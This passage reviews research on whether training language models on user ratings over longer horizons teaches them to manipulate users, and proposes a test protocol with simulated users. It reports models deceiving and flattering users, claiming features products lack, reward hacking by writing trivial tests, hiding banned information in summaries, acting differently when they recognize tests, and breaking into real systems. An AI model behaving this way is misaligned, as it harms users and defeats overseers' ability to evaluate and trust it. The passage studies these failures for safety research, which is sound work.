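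El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 people with different biographies. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the version the majority chose and, in a second variant, to predict the audience's comments as well. The audience saw each message only once, so the horizon was a single step.

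The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their original versions. Misleading or harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons. In the tenth, disinformation in Llama's social media posts became less common. The 188.6% increase in disinformation reported in the abstract was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts.

The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in the run that produced that gain. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

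El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, very close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. But misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6% of that model's pitches, so most of the gain must have come from something other than deception, such as better writing.

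*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied when a simulated user rates a chatbot. A simulated shopper who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one. The shopper then rates the chatbot either immediately or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked.

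The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people. They scored each decision as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Decision score | Regret rate |
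|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's immediate ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so a company that collected only these ratings would have missed the harm. The experiment changed how much the shopper knew when rating the chatbot, but not the chatbot's training horizon.

### Training over whole conversations

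In conversations with several turns, a model can mislead someone gradually. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure this by how far from the truth the listener's beliefs end up, which they call belief misalignment. Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. A seller who hints at a garage might raise this to 90%, while an honest one might lower it to 10%. Both change the buyer's belief by 40 points, but only the hint moves it away from the truth. Belief misalignment agreed with people's judgments of deception better than the other measures tested in the paper.

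In one study, eight models deceived the listener in about 26% of turns when given apparently harmless goals. Multi-turn reinforcement learning that penalized deception produced a model that deceived 77.6% less than other instruction-tuned models. The study compares models and measures of deception, but it doesn't compare training over whole conversations with training over shorter horizons. The listener's beliefs can be compared with a known truth, which is useful for a manipulation test. However, those beliefs are an LLM's estimates, unlike the stored preferences of a RecSim user.

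Other researchers train over whole conversations to make agents better at their tasks. *MIMESIS* runs several complete conversations for each task and reinforces replies from those that score above the group's average. An early reply can therefore earn credit for the final result, including for any influence it had on the user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains tool-using agents with simulated users who leave out information the task depends on. Neither study was designed to compare training horizons or test for manipulation.

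### What shortening the horizon can fix

Farquhar and colleagues, whose MONA study varied the horizon in a grid, also tested language models on two-step tasks. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where approval is an overseer's score for how promising each step looks.

In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another if the program passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which gave the first step credit for the second reward, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With a one-step horizon, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, more demanding tests.

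In the other task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always indicated the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary learner learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, but the myopic one did not. The horizon varied only between one step and two, but the supervision was otherwise identical, which makes this a cleaner test of the horizon than any of the experiments with simulated users, although neither task includes a user to manipulate.

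MONA would not have prevented the harm in the therapy setting, where the training horizon was already only one reply. In the advice setting, it would remove the credit a reply gets for a better rating later, but the model could still gain by telling users what they want to hear now.

The method also fails if approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the loan task and used the result as approval, the hints about nationality returned. This makes them wary of Liang and colleagues' approach, in which users rate a chatbot after seeing what happened. Liang and colleagues reply in effect that the chatbot can't distort their simulated outcomes, because the model that generates them need not be given the conversation. That argument holds for a shopper with a fixed requirement. If the chatbot could change what the shopper wanted, a rating after the outcome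 could reward it for doing so.

### Audits in which a model plays the user

Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, tests finished models and does not train them. A researcher gives an auditor model a short instruction, such as to look for sycophancy. The auditor invents a situation and plays the user, and a judge model grades the transcript.

The audits in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* could last up to 30 auditor turns. *LH-Deception* (2025) points out that most tests of deception last only one or a few turns, and simulates much longer interactions. But a long conversation is different from a long training horizon. Studying the horizon with an audit would require two models that differed only in how far ahead they were trained to optimize.

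An audit can also miss behavior aimed at a few people. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the auditor plays users drawn at random, it must play 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable user. Playing only gullible users would be more efficient, but it would not expose a model that targets people with some other trait, such as liking red. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that results can depend on the background material the auditor receives, so two audits are hard to compare unless their auditors had the same material.

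### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company changed how it used feedback from real people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

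The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company's pre-release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

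The live experiment measured ratings, preferences between replies and usage. Since ratings were also part of the reward, it could hardly have shown OpenAI whether people liked a model for the wrong reasons. People in the shopping study also had trouble telling a dishonest chatbot from an honest one before they saw the outcome.

GPT-4o's behavior was obvious enough for OpenAI to act within days. A model that flattered only 2% of its users could have gone unnoticed for much longer. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

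### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it.

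Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the assumption behind the simulated users that some people reward replies that may harm them. A model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score.

Sharma and colleagues found that such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who gave feedback could explain the increase. They analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not follow how a person's values changed over months.

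*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chat logs from people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. People who were already attached to the chatbot may have talked longer anyway. Whatever the cause, a developer who rewarded conversation length would probably reinforce romantic replies.

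The share of people at risk may be well below 2%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, though attachment doesn't necessarily make someone reward harmful advice.

### When the model recognizes the test

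A recommender in RecSim receives the same kinds of numbers from simulated users as it would from real ones, but a language model reads text, which may contain signs that the user is simulated. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognized alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for this ability in six models using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate test prompts from deployment prompts by reading a model's internal activity. At each model's best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7, which means that, given one prompt of each kind, it would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that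 larger models detect tests better, with each doubling of size multiplying the measured ability by about the same factor (a power law).

A probe may detect differences in writing style that the model ignores. Researchers also need to show that recognizing a test changes what the model does. When Kissane and colleagues made their coding audits more realistic, the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems. The assessment found that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real.

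A manipulation test could be wrong in either direction if the model can recognize simulated users. A model that learned to treat people differently according to their favorite color could also learn to treat simulated and real users differently. It might flatter only the simulated users who trained it, and the test would exaggerate the danger. Or it might have learned from real users' feedback to manipulate them, yet behave well with a simulated user, and the test would miss the danger. Such a model could easily recognize the simulated customers in tau-bench, who were polite about three times as often as people.

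## Designing a manipulation test: a worked protocol

An assistant that learns from users' ratings may manipulate them more if its training counts ratings further into the future. Williams and Carroll came closest to testing this with simulated users, but training was unstable in their runs of up to ten steps. The protocol below is a proposal for a fuller test. It adapts the methods of recommender research to an existing case. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* describes an assistant trained to maximize the average rating that a simulated user gave across a conversation.

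### The claim and its measures

Suppose Ana asks an assistant for advice about her woodworking business and gives a thumbs-up to 40% of its honest replies. She approves of 10% of replies that undermine her confidence in her own judgment, but after five such replies in a row she depends on the assistant and approves of 60% of its later replies. These approval rates are the same as the click rates from her news feed, so manipulation again yields more total discounted approval than honesty when the discount factor is above about 0.90.

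The researcher first writes down a claim that the results could contradict, in this case that training with a discount factor above 0.90 makes the assistant undermine users like Ana more often than training with a lower one. The claim covers only manipulation that takes several steps. Farquhar and colleagues similarly define multi-step reward hacking as a strategy that needs at least two steps to pay off. Flattery that earns an immediate thumbs-up doesn't qualify. As *Position* argues, feedback on single replies already rewards that kind of comfort, so a count of all manipulative replies could stay level or fall as the horizon grows.

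The researcher also fixes the outcome measures before training anything, because when Winecoff and colleagues replicated an earlier simulation, a one-line change to a measure reversed a conclusion. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) find that studies of AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, often lack hypotheses and control conditions. They point out that a model can fall short of perfect behavior through randomness alone. The test should therefore compare differently trained assistants with each other rather than compare one assistant with perfection.

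The test needs separate measures of what the assistant does and what happens to the user. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had people discuss public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt, in 30.3% of replies when told to use such cues and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often the model changed people's views.

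For Ana's assistant, one measure is the share of replies that undermine her judgment, as scored by graders who don't know how the assistant was trained. The other is the change in her confidence, which the simulator stores as a number. Her ratings show whether training worked, but they can't measure harm. Sharma and colleagues found that real users approve of potentially harmful conversations more often than they approve of conversations overall.

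### Training arms that differ only in horizon

The researcher trains three versions of the same model, with discount factors of 0, 0.8 and 0.95. The break-even point lies between 0.8 and 0.95, so if the incentive explains the manipulation, only the 0.95 version should manipulate users. A test with only 0 and 0.95 could not distinguish this pattern from a gradual increase in manipulation as the discount factor rises.

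Conversations must also be long enough for undermining Ana to increase the discounted total of thumbs-up. With a discount factor of 0.95, this takes at least 17 replies. Over 40 replies, undermining her raises the total from 6.97 to 8.20. With a discount factor of 0.8, it lowers the total from 2.00 to 1.32 over the same number of replies.

Changing the horizon takes some care, because a common training method has no setting for it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several conversations about the same task and, as *Not Every User Says It All* explains, gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. An assistant trained this way is not myopic. The researcher instead needs to credit reply t with

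rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the rating. The simulated user rates each reply before the conversation continues, so that no rating reflects later events. With 40 replies, this sum can be 17 times as large at 0.95 as at 0, so the researcher rescales the credits to have the same spread in every arm. Otherwise the arms would also differ in how strongly each update changes the model.

The researcher then tests each arm after a fixed number of updates. Williams and Carroll instead tested the version with the highest reward, as a company probably would. In this protocol, choosing the version with the best ratings over whole conversations would favor long-term strategies even in the myopic arm, much as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

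Each arm needs about ten training runs. In *Not Every User Says It All*, three runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 percentage points in task success, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If manipulation rates vary as much between runs, the difference between two arms has a margin of error of about 8 points with three runs per arm and 3.4 points with ten. A pilot study can provide a better estimate of this variation.

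Finally, the researcher adds a positive control, an easy version of the task that shows whether the training method can discover a delayed reward. Suppose a single undermining reply raises Ana's later approval to 90%. The reply then increases total discounted reward whenever the discount factor is above 0.375, so the agents in the 0.8 and 0.95 arms should learn to use it, and the myopic agent should not. The idea for this control comes from Krueger and colleagues' unit tests.

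### Users who cannot be influenced

The researcher trains every arm again on users whose approval rates never change. Undermining these users only loses thumbs-up, so if the 0.95 arm still undermines them, something other than the benefit of influencing them must be the cause. For example, long-horizon training may be less stable and produce more bad replies of every kind. Kasirzadeh and Evans built this comparison into their definition of user tampering but did not run it.

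After training, all the assistants talk to the same influenceable users. If each assistant talked only to the kind of user it had trained with, users' confidence would fall in one group and stay fixed in the other, even if both assistants wrote identical replies.

Suppose that, after training with influenceable users, 4% of the myopic arm's replies undermine Ana, compared with 15% of the 0.95 arm's. After training with the other users, the figures are 3% and 9%. The estimated effect of being able to gain from influence is then

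(15 − 4) − (9 − 3) = 5 percentage points

A study without the control would have reported 11.

It is hard to make an LLM user impossible to influence, because a prompt telling it to be stubborn would also change how it talks. *Not Every User Says It All* avoids a similar problem by deleting parts of the simulated user's messages after the LLM writes them, instead of asking the LLM to be vague. In the manipulation test, a program can store Ana's confidence and calculate her ratings, while the LLM only writes her messages. In the control, the program then keeps her confidence constant.

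### Several rules for how users change

Nobody has measured how months of conversation with an assistant change what people approve of. Chat logs are of limited help because they generally leave out why users say what they say, as *MIMESIS* points out. The researcher therefore repeats the experiment under several possible rules for how approval changes, and records a prediction for each in advance.

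| Rule | What happens to Ana | Arm that should manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden dependence | After five undermining replies in a row, she approves of 60% of later replies | 0.95 |
| Gradual dependence | Each undermining reply raises her later approval by 4 points, up to 60% | 0.95 |
| Brief dependence | Five undermining replies raise her approval to 60%, but only for the next five replies | None |
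| Resentment | She approves of one flattering reply 60% of the time, then of only 30% of later replies | 0 |

Brief dependence is the most useful check. The assistant can still influence Ana, but it loses 1.5 thumbs-up and gains only one, so manipulation never produces a net gain in ratings at any horizon. If the assistant undermines her anyway, it must be for some reason other than the ratings.

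Resentment works like the clickbait example, where a longer horizon protects users. Flattering Ana early increases total discounted approval only if the discount factor is below two thirds. In the 0.8 and 0.95 arms, the model will probably flatter her only in the last reply, when there is no later approval to lose, so the analysis should exclude that reply.

### Unfamiliar simulators and consenting people

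Training can exploit a simulator's errors, so the researcher tests the assistants on simulators they were not trained on. This check is especially important for the 0.95 arm because, as Lin and colleagues warn, small errors in a simulated user's responses can compound over repeated interactions.

Dialogue researchers have long used a similar test. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) describes a 2005 method that trains a policy on each of several simulators and tests every policy on all of them. In *ConvLab-3* (2022), a policy trained with the simulator ABUS excelled only on ABUS. A policy trained with another simulator, GenTUS, did best on two of the three simulators and only slightly worse than the ABUS policy on ABUS. A manipulation test should therefore include several simulators that the recommender wasn't trained on, built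 on different LLMs.

The test's result can also depend on when in training it is run. In an exploratory study in *Not Every User Says It All*, policies trained with either of two simulated users did better with their own user after four passes through the training data, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. The researcher should therefore choose several points in training beforehand and report the results at all of them.

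People then talk to a sample of the trained assistants. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) compared systems trained with different simulators by hiring people to use and rate them. A manipulation test needs stricter limits, because the assistants may have learned to harm the people who use them. Williams and Carroll gave cost and possible ethical problems as reasons for not running their experiment on real users.

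Akbulut and colleagues show how to do this with low stakes. Their 10,101 participants made decisions about invented investment funds, supplements and nonprofits, with only a small bonus at risk. An ethics committee supervised the study, and participants had to pass a quiz on the debriefing. For Ana's assistant, volunteers could ask for advice about an invented business, after agreeing that the assistant might mislead them. The researcher would measure their confidence before the conversation, after it and a week later. The assistants would not learn from these conversations, and participants could stop at any time.

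The comparison also tests the rules for how users change. If five undermining replies raised real people's approval only from 40% to 45%, the break-even discount factor would be about 0.97, and the 0.95 arm would have gained nothing by manipulating them. The sample should cover the places where people will use the assistant, since Akbulut and colleagues found that effects in India differed from those in the United Kingdom and United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But ethical limits would exclude people in crisis, so this step can't confirm what the assistants would do to the most vulnerable users.

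### Rare vulnerable users

When 2% of users are vulnerable, as in Williams and Carroll's targeting experiment, the chance that n randomly drawn users include at least one of them is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives the 149 users an audit would need. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 real conversations, and at that rate the researcher would need 898 conversations.

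One vulnerable user is too few to measure how an assistant treats vulnerable users. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 149 includes three of them on average. If the assistant manipulates none of those three, its true rate of manipulating vulnerable users could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If it manipulates none of 100 vulnerable users, the upper limit falls to 3%, but a random sample would need about 5,000 users to include that many.

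The overall average also hides the risk to vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an assistant that manipulates all of them and nobody else has the same overall rate as one that manipulates 2% of users regardless of vulnerability. A vulnerable user's risk is 100% with the first assistant and 2% with the second.

Grading errors make the average even less useful. If graders wrongly flag 5% of harmless conversations, a harmless assistant scores 5% and the targeting one 6.9%. The researcher would need about 2,400 randomly drawn users per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 20 vulnerable users in each arm instead, graders would flag about one conversation with the harmless assistant and all 20 with the targeting one.

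The researcher should therefore keep vulnerable users at 2% of the population during training, test equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, and report each group's results separately. The researcher can still calculate an overall rate by giving the vulnerable group a weight of 2%.

This works only if the researcher knows who is vulnerable, and an assistant may target people by a trait that nobody thought to check. Searching many traits makes false positives likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one is 64%. The researcher can search for affected groups in half of the conversations and test any finding on the other half.

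### Conclusions that the results permit

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Manipulation rises at 0.95 under both lasting-dependence rules (sudden and gradual), but not in the no-influence control, and persists on unfamiliar simulators | Longer-horizon training taught this assistant to manipulate users who change in these ways |
| The effect appears under one rule only | The conclusion depends on whether real people follow that rule |
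| The effect is as large in the no-influence control | The horizon affected behavior, but not because influencing users paid |
| The effect appears only on the training simulator | The assistant probably exploited a peculiarity of that simulator |
| Only vulnerable users are affected | The assistant targets them, and the average understates their risk |
| No arm manipulates, but the positive control works | This training method did not find manipulation under the tested rules |
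| No arm manipulates, and the positive control fails | No conclusion about the horizon |

If an effect appears under gradual but not sudden dependence, the assistant may never have tried five undermining replies in a row. The researcher can check the training conversations for such sequences. If there are none, the effect is missing under sudden dependence because the assistant didn't explore that strategy, not because it lacked an incentive to use it.

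### Common errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Conversations end before manipulation pays | The arms behave alike under every dependence rule, although the positive control works |
| Later ratings affect the myopic arm's training | The myopic arm learns the positive control |
| Training is too weak | The 0.95 arm fails the positive control |
| There are too few runs | The order of the arms changes from run to run |
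| Graders mistake ordinary errors for manipulation | The untrained model and the no-influence control also have high rates |
| The simulated user's prompt invites manipulation | The rate falls sharply when the researcher rewords the prompt |

Short conversations are standard in tests of finished models, so it is easy to use them here by mistake. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for example, uses at most six turns. That limit would leave Ana's assistant only one reply in which to benefit from the previous five.

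Summerfield and colleagues give examples of the last two errors in the table. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they could have been bad moves. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee learning sign language, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

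### What does not carry over from recommenders

The feed in the user-tampering experiment chose among three news sources, so researchers could see its strategy in what it showed and when. An assistant can write almost anything, and the break-even calculation covers only the strategies the researcher thought of. The assistant in the 0.8 arm might find a strategy that earns reward sooner, such as frightening Ana into dependence with a single reply. Manipulation below the calculated break-even point is therefore a reason to read the conversations before concluding that the training was faulty.

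Recommender companies can also run live experiments relatively cheaply, because they collect clicks automatically. A manipulation test with human participants needs recruitment, consent, measures of belief and a debriefing for each person, so it can check only a small part of the simulation's results.

Unlike a conventional recommender, a language model may also recognize a simulated user from its writing. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw one conversation with a real user and one with a simulated user, and had to pick the real one. They were right over 98% of the time when a general-purpose LLM played the simulated user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when the simulator had been trained for realism. Such a simulator would remove many clues, although a language model might still notice some that people miss.

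A model can also recognize a test from the situation it presents. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that this may be unavoidable when a test involves high-stakes tasks that models rarely perform in deployment. It measures how often models mention being tested and how well they can distinguish tests from real use when asked. A model's silence is weak evidence that it has not recognized a test, since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say when it recognized one.

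The researcher can at least check whether realism matters by giving the same stored preferences and rating rule to two simulated users, one obviously artificial and one convincing. If an assistant manipulates only one of them, its behavior depends on how the user writes, and the measured rate of manipulation can't be assumed to hold for real users.
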